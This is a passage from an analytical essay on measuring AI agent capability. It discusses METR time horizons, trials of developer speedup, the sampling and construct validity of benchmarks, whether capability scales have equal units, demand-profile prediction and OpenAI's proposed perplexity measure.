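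OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check over a slightly longer period. TechRadar reports that the company's internal version of the ECI has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. At that rate it would rise 9.6 points in seven months, so by the five-point rule horizons should have grown by a factor of 3.8 between March and October. The 80% horizons fitted above grew by a factor of only 1.3, which agrees with Naam. But because of rounding, the true factor could be anything from less than 1 to more than 2, even before allowing for errors in the success rates.

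The 50% horizon is more reliable here because it needs less extrapolation. It grew by a factor of 2.6, doubling about every five months, compared with a little over four months on METR's trend since 2023. Progress on OpenAI's real tasks looks somewhat slower than on benchmarks. Part of the growth may come from researchers choosing more suitable tasks, in which case agents have improved more slowly than this and the gap between real tasks and benchmarks has widened faster.

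Naam may still be right about reliability. Between March and October, the odds of success grew by a factor of 2.9 on the two-to-four-hour tasks and 3.6 on the longer ones. If the same pattern held for short tasks, agents would have improved much less on them. That could happen if many of the remaining failures on short tasks came from unclear requests or broken tools, which a better model can't always overcome. Measuring success rates on tasks of 10 or 20 minutes, and listing the causes of failure separately, would test this.

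### Trials with experienced developers

Another test of an agent's practical value is whether it makes people faster. In a randomised trial with early-2025 tools, METR allowed experienced open-source developers to use AI on some tasks but not on others. The developers took 19% longer on the tasks where they could use it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model of that period, had a time horizon of about an hour.

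An agent can succeed quite often and still slow people down. Suppose a task takes a developer 60 minutes by hand, and the agent succeeds 30% of the time. If writing the request and checking the result takes 30 minutes, the average time is

30 + 0.7 × 60 = 72 minutes,

which is 20% longer than working without AI. Developers can't safely skip the checking, since METR (2025) found that none of the agent-written changes it reviewed were ready to merge as they stood.

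The trial's result no longer applies to current tools. In its progress report for December 2025 to February 2026, METR says that new data suggest more recent models speed developers up materially. Some developers also refused to take part or kept certain tasks out of the study because they expected AI to speed up that work, so METR now considers this kind of trial unreliable.

Suppose a developer has equal numbers of two kinds of task, and each takes two hours by hand. AI doesn't help with the first kind but halves the time for the second, so it saves 25% overall. If the developer withholds half of the second kind from the study, the measured saving falls to about 17%, and if they withhold all of it, the measured saving is zero. METR therefore thinks the true speedup was probably larger than its raw data show.

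Timing individual tasks can also mislead when developers run several agents at once. A developer who needs an hour per task by hand might give three tasks to three agents and finish them all in 90 minutes. A trial would record each task as taking 50% longer, although the developer got through the work twice as fast. Working this way is now common at OpenAI, where more than two-thirds of researchers had at least four agents running at once at their daily peak.

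Running more agents doesn't guarantee more useful work. OpenAI's agents ran for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day in October, 11 times as much as in May. The Rundown AI points out that running time is a weak indicator of output quality. Researchers in OpenAI's interviews complained about low-quality work, and TechRadar reports that tasks that appear finished can need substantial correction.

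Researchers still value the agents highly. In a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's staff to keep the best coding agents for three months. Infobae reports that 27 of 28 researchers in another internal poll preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career human engineer with a 2024 model. These are hypothetical choices by employees of the company that makes the agents, so they are weak evidence of how much time the agents save. But an agent that can't reliably complete a half-hour task alone can still be very useful to someone who knows which tasks to give it and how to check the results.

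## Conditions a faithful metric would have to meet

Benchmarks and workplace records can give very different pictures of similar agents. A measure that could support general claims about what agents can do, and how fast they are improving, would have to meet five conditions:

- The tasks are a sample from a defined population of work, and the evaluator knows how likely each task was to enter the sample.
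- Two agents with the same score have the same chance of success on any given task, whoever built them and whenever they came out.
- If someone uses the score to claim a rate of progress, one unit means the same amount everywhere on the scale.
- The score predicts success on tasks outside the test.
- The stated uncertainty covers the choice of tasks as well as chance differences between runs.

Not every use of a metric requires all five conditions. A company choosing an agent for its bookkeeping needs a fair sample of its bookkeeping tasks, but it doesn't need equal units.

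### Tasks from a defined population

Suppose a firm keeps a log of 1,000 tasks, 900 short and 100 long. An evaluator draws 50 of each at random, and an agent solves 80% of the short ones and 20% of the long ones. The plain average is 50%, but the firm can expect the agent to solve 74% of the whole log. In general, if there are N tasks in the population, and task i has success rate sᵢ and had a chance πᵢ of entering the sample, the estimate is

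success rate in the population = (1/N) Σ sᵢ / πᵢ,

where the sum covers the sampled tasks. Without those chances, a score describes only the tasks in the test. METR had no rigid rule for choosing the tasks it added in January 2026, so nobody can convert its results into a time horizon for software work in general.

Few benchmark designers sample this way. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from six leading conferences. Only 17.1% of the benchmarks used any random sampling. In 12.3%, the designers took whatever data were easy to get, and in another 27.0% they did so for part of the benchmark. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

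Data chosen for convenience can mislead in ways that are easy to miss. Bean and colleagues give the example of a maths exam that students sit without calculators. The exam uses numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score doesn't show how well it would handle larger numbers, where language models often make mistakes.

Designers also have to say what they want to measure before they can sample it. About 78% of the benchmarks came with a definition, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. (These percentages are approximate, because reviewers who read the same papers agreed only moderately. The review also stops at 2024, before most of the current agent benchmarks.)

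OpenAI's records of the tasks its researchers give to agents are closer to a defined population, but that population changes as researchers delegate different work.

### Scores that keep their meaning

The meaning of a score can change if a model has seen the answers, the evaluator changes the scaffold, or new tasks happen to suit new models. The last problem is hard to detect because evaluators need new tasks once models have solved the old ones.

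Gregory Lewis (2026) suggests in *General capability* that new tasks may explain why progress seemed to speed up in 2024. Many new benchmarks that year tested maths, coding and multi-step reasoning, just as developers began to release models good at these. He found that in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), benchmarks released since the start of 2024 have slopes on average about 1.5 times as steep as older ones, so the same improvement in a model raises its score on them by more.

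METR's collection may have a similar problem. Scores on it begin to rise faster at about 25%, roughly where models finish the single-step tasks and start on the longer ones. If the longer tasks separate models more sharply, steady improvement would look like a sudden acceleration. The ECI and METR's chart would then agree because they share a flaw, so their agreement wouldn't be evidence that either is right.

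Lewis describes his evidence as far from conclusive. The same data would appear if progress really sped up and the newer benchmarks happened to have steeper slopes. To find out whether progress sped up, evaluators could keep a private set of tasks covering a wide range of difficulty and give it to every new model alongside the latest tests. They would also have to run older models on the new tasks before developers withdraw those models.

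### Units of equal size

On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, one unit means the same amount everywhere. A ratio scale, such as length in metres, also has a true zero, so ten metres is twice as long as five. 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C in the same sense, because the Celsius scale has no true zero.

Lewis's main argument is that no measure of AI capability has units of equal size. A score has to reflect the quantity the test measures, and that quantity has to reflect what people care about. Both relationships can be approximate if we only want to know which model is better, but they have to be almost exact if we want to know how much better it is. Someone who runs 100 metres in 10 seconds is twice as fast as someone who takes 20, because that is nearly what "fast" means. But a pupil who answers six maths questions out of ten isn't 50% better at maths than one who answers four.

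The same problem affects the claim that AI capability is growing exponentially. The table shows time horizons from Lee in two ways, rounded to whole blocks.

| Model | Time horizon | One block per hour | One block per doubling since GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 30 seconds | | |
| GPT-4 | 4 minutes | | ███ |
| o1 | 40 minutes | █ | ██████ |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours | ███ | ████████ |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | ████████████ | ██████████ |

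In hours, three-quarters of the progress came between GPT-5 and Opus 4.6. In doublings, that step was less than a fifth of the total. (The models didn't come out at even intervals, so the table doesn't show the faster doubling since 2024.)

If a horizon starts at h₀ and doubles every d months, then after t months

h = h₀ × 2^(t/d)  and  log₂ h = log₂ h₀ + t/d.

Capability is growing exponentially if it is proportional to the time horizon h, but by the same amount each month if it is proportional to log₂ h. Both measures describe the same results and put the models in the same order. Capability could also be proportional to the square root of h, in which case it would still grow exponentially but take twice as long to double.

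Lewis thinks that measuring horizons in hours exaggerates recent progress. On METR's corrected figures, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 719. If capability is proportional to the horizon, the 426-minute gain between them is a bigger advance than all the progress in AI up to Opus 4.5. Measured in doublings, the gain is 1.3, compared with about 13 from GPT-2 to Opus 4.5.

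He suggests that the exponential comes from how people work, because the time a person needs grows exponentially as tasks get harder. Steady improvement in an AI system would then make its time horizon grow exponentially. He finds that a model's horizon doubles with each rise of about six percentage points in its plain score on METR's tasks. A chart of the plain scores would therefore show roughly steady progress where METR's chart shows exponential growth.

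Capability indices depend on an assumption about the curve that links ability to scores. Suppose three models score 50%, 73% and 88% on a benchmark. With the logistic curve that Epoch AI uses, the two gaps in ability between them are equal. With a straight line, the first gap is about one and a half times as large as the second. Lewis points out that Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line, cut off at the top and bottom, and that it explained almost the same share of the variation in scores as the logistic curve (the two R² values were 0.864 and 0.868). The data therefore barely help to choose between them.

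The choice of curve mostly affects small differences between models. Lewis's more serious objection is that the ECI assumes the same shape of curve for every benchmark. If each benchmark could have its own shape, evaluators could stretch or squeeze the capability scale without changing the predicted scores, as long as the models stayed in order.

### Hours and predictions as replies

A supporter of time horizons can reply that hours don't need to stand for anything else. An hour of human work is a real unit with a true zero, so it makes sense to say that one agent can do tasks four times as long as another agent can. Lewis accepts that employers pay for labour by the hour, so a longer horizon might be a rough guide to economic value.

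He doubts that the relationship is close, though. In METR's studies of developers, AI went from slowing them down by about 20% to speeding them up by about 20%, with many caveats, while time horizons grew from about one hour to five. Task length is also a less precise unit than it seems, because it depends on who does the task.

Another reply is that a scale's units can be justified by what the scale predicts. Early thermometers used mercury or alcohol, which expand slightly unevenly, so the two kinds disagreed between fixed points such as freezing and boiling. Scientists gradually improved their instruments and their theory together until they had a temperature scale that didn't depend on the liquid. Lewis himself raises this possibility for AI, but warns that there are few comparable fixed points to check a scale against.

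Evaluators could start with a specific outcome, such as the staff time an agent saves. If each doubling of the horizon saved about the same number of additional hours a week, doublings would be equal units for measuring that outcome. Other outcomes might need different scales. An autopilot may be useless until it is right 99.99% of the time, while a system that makes one scientific breakthrough in a hundred attempts could already be very valuable.

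Lewis's argument undermines the claim that AI is becoming exponentially more capable, unless somebody can show that capability is proportional to hours. Using any other measure to call a system "twice as capable" would likewise require showing that capability is proportional to that measure. The argument doesn't affect the narrower claim that time horizons on METR's tasks double every few months.

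### Predicting success on other tasks

Construct validity is how well a test measures what its designers say it measures. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two requirements that psychologists have used since the 1950s. Tests of the same ability should give similar results (convergent validity), and those results should differ from the results of tests for other abilities (discriminant validity).

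In the simplest statistical model, a score on benchmark j is

xⱼ = λⱼ × ability + eⱼ,

where λⱼ is how strongly the benchmark reflects the ability and eⱼ is everything else that affects the score. On a standardised scale, two maths tests with λ values of 0.9 and 0.8 should have a correlation of 0.72. If a writing test correlates with them just as strongly, the scores give little reason to think that they measure maths in particular.

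Just over half of the benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed offered any evidence of construct validity. Only 35.2% compared their benchmark with others on the same subject, and 31.2% compared it with a more realistic setting.

Prediction is a harder test because an evaluator can check it on tasks that weren't used to build the measure. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether a model would answer individual questions correctly. They wrote 18 scales for a question's demands, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science, or understanding what other people believe. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 and above.

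GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on all 18 scales. On a sample, its ratings agreed closely with the consensus of five people (0.86 on average, where 1 is perfect agreement). One of the 18 scales rises with the logarithm of the time a competent person needs to complete the task. METR uses that time as its only measure of difficulty.

A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. To estimate it, Zhou and colleagues use only questions that demand at least as much on that scale as on any other. Llama-3.1-405B, for example, has an ability of 4.3 in natural science and answers 62% of the relevant questions correctly. If an evaluator added many copies of the hardest questions, the model's percentage would fall below 40%, but its ability would stay at 4.3. The estimate also doesn't change when new models come out, because it uses only the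 model's own results.

Comparing abilities with demands can also explain a failure. If a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model will probably fail because the second demand exceeds its ability.

To make the predictions, the researchers trained a small statistical program separately for each of 15 models, using the ratings and an additional rating of how hard each question is to answer by guessing. They compared these programs with a language model they trained to predict success from the question's text. The table shows the chance that each method assigns a higher probability of success to a question the tested model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing would score 0.5, as would predicting the tested model's average score for every question.

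| Questions to predict | From demand ratings | From the question's text |
|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Tasks left out of training | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Whole benchmarks left out of training | 0.75 | 0.69 |

The demand ratings matter most on unfamiliar benchmarks, where evaluators most need predictions. The predicted probabilities were off by about 1 percentage point on familiar tasks, compared with 4 for the text-based method, and by about 4 points on new benchmarks, compared with 12.

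Predictions worsened more on new benchmarks for models that reason before answering. The score for OpenAI's o1 fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks, while the score for GPT-4o fell only from 0.88 to 0.83. Zhou and colleagues think one reason is that they had too few questions hard enough for the best models. Current models reason far better than o1, so the method would need much harder questions today. It also covers only text questions, so it may not predict whether an agent will finish a day's work on a computer.

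### Uncertainty about the choice of tasks

Only 16.0% of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. Even an interval can be far too narrow if it covers only chance differences between runs. If an evaluator runs an agent r times on each of m tasks drawn at random, the standard error of its average success rate is

√(B/m + W/(m × r)),

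where B is the variance between tasks and W is the variance between runs of the same task. GPT-5's results on tasks near its time horizon suggest that B is about 0.17 and W about 0.08. With 50 tasks and eight runs of each, the standard error is six percentage points. An evaluator who ignored the choice of tasks would put it at 1.4.

More runs of the same tasks would hardly help, since even an unlimited number would leave a standard error of 5.8 points. Spreading the same 400 runs across 400 different tasks would reduce it to 2.5 points, but this would be very expensive for long tasks.

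METR's intervals account for the choice of tasks. Its researcher Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved an early estimate for Opus 4.6 from about 14 and a half hours to eight or 20. But resampling only shows how results vary within the kinds of task already in the collection. If a collection contains no negotiation tasks, its interval can't show how well the agent would negotiate.

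### Perplexity as a shared measure

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure that involves no tasks at all. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* recommends comparing developers' base models by how well they predict text. A base model is a language model after its first and largest stage of training, before the developer trains it to follow instructions or solve problems. For a text of N tokens, its log-perplexity is

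L = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. At about 0.76, Pachocki says, a model began to produce groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics. With natural logarithms, the usual choice, these values mean that the models typically gave the right token a probability of 37%, 40% and 47%.

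The main advantage is that developers can apply the same test to models several years apart, without writing harder tasks or deciding whether an answer is good enough. OpenAI tests its models on a fixed sample of its own code that they have not trained on, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

Perplexity also misses large gains in capability. Pachocki acknowledges that reasoning in writing greatly improves what a model can do without lowering its perplexity. On OpenAI's chart, the base models of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar perplexity, yet the time horizon rose from about four minutes for GPT-4 to six hours for GPT-5.2.

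The perplexity score also hasn't predicted which abilities would appear. Pachocki writes that it wasn't clear in advance what models could do at each level, and he doesn't know what to expect at 0.68 to 0.70. Google DeepMind researchers say a low score doesn't prove accuracy, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

Equal drops in log-perplexity don't represent equal improvements. Some of the text is impossible to predict, so log-perplexity can't fall to zero, and nobody knows how low it can go. Suppose the floor is 0.6. A drop from 0.99 to 0.91 then removes about a fifth of the avoidable error, while an equal drop from 0.76 to 0.68 removes half.

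Log-perplexity per token is difficult to compare across companies because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one model splits a passage into 25 tokens with a log-perplexity of 0.8 per token, and another splits it into 20 with a log-perplexity of 1.0. They predict the passage equally well, since 25 × 0.8 and 20 × 1.0 are both 20. Dividing that total by the length of the passage in bytes would solve this, but companies would still have to agree on a text. OpenAI's code is a natural choice for OpenAI, but it may favour models trained on similar code.

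Pachocki wants developers to agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they can monitor models well enough, though he hasn't proposed a first limit. Such a limit needs scores that rank models correctly and mean the same thing at every company, but it doesn't need equal units. Written reasoning and other later training could still make a model on the permitted side of the limit more capable than one beyond it, so perplexity could only work alongside tests of what the finished systems can do.

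### The measures against the conditions

None of the five kinds of measure in the table meets every condition. Binary and partial-credit scores could meet more of them if evaluators sampled tasks properly and reported better intervals. Time horizons and capability indices have a harder problem with units, which more data of the same kind won't solve. Demand profiles have the best evidence of predicting success on new tasks, but so far that evidence covers only questions, not long pieces of work.

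| Measure | Defined population | Same meaning over time | Equal units | Predicts other tasks | Uncertainty includes tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary success rate | Possible, but rare | Only on fixed tasks that models haven't seen | Yes for tasks solved, no for ability | Poorly, since it can't tell easy tasks from hard ones | Possible, but rare |
| Time horizon | No, METR chose tasks without a strict sampling rule | Partly, but new tasks change the results | Yes for hours, unproven for capability | Partly in software, poorly elsewhere | Yes, within the kinds of task tested |
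| Partial-credit score | Possible, but rare | Only with fixed tasks, milestones and weights | No, points depend on the chosen weights | Little evidence | Possible, but rare |
| Capability index | No, it uses the benchmarks that exist | Partly, but new benchmarks can shift old scores | Only if the assumed curve is right | Fairly well for benchmarks, unproven for work | Partly, since the benchmarks aren't a random sample |
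| Demand profile | No, the questions come from existing benchmarks | Mostly, if the scales and the rater stay the same | Unproven, since the levels depend on written descriptions | Well for new questions, less well for new benchmarks | Partly, through tests on left-out benchmarks |
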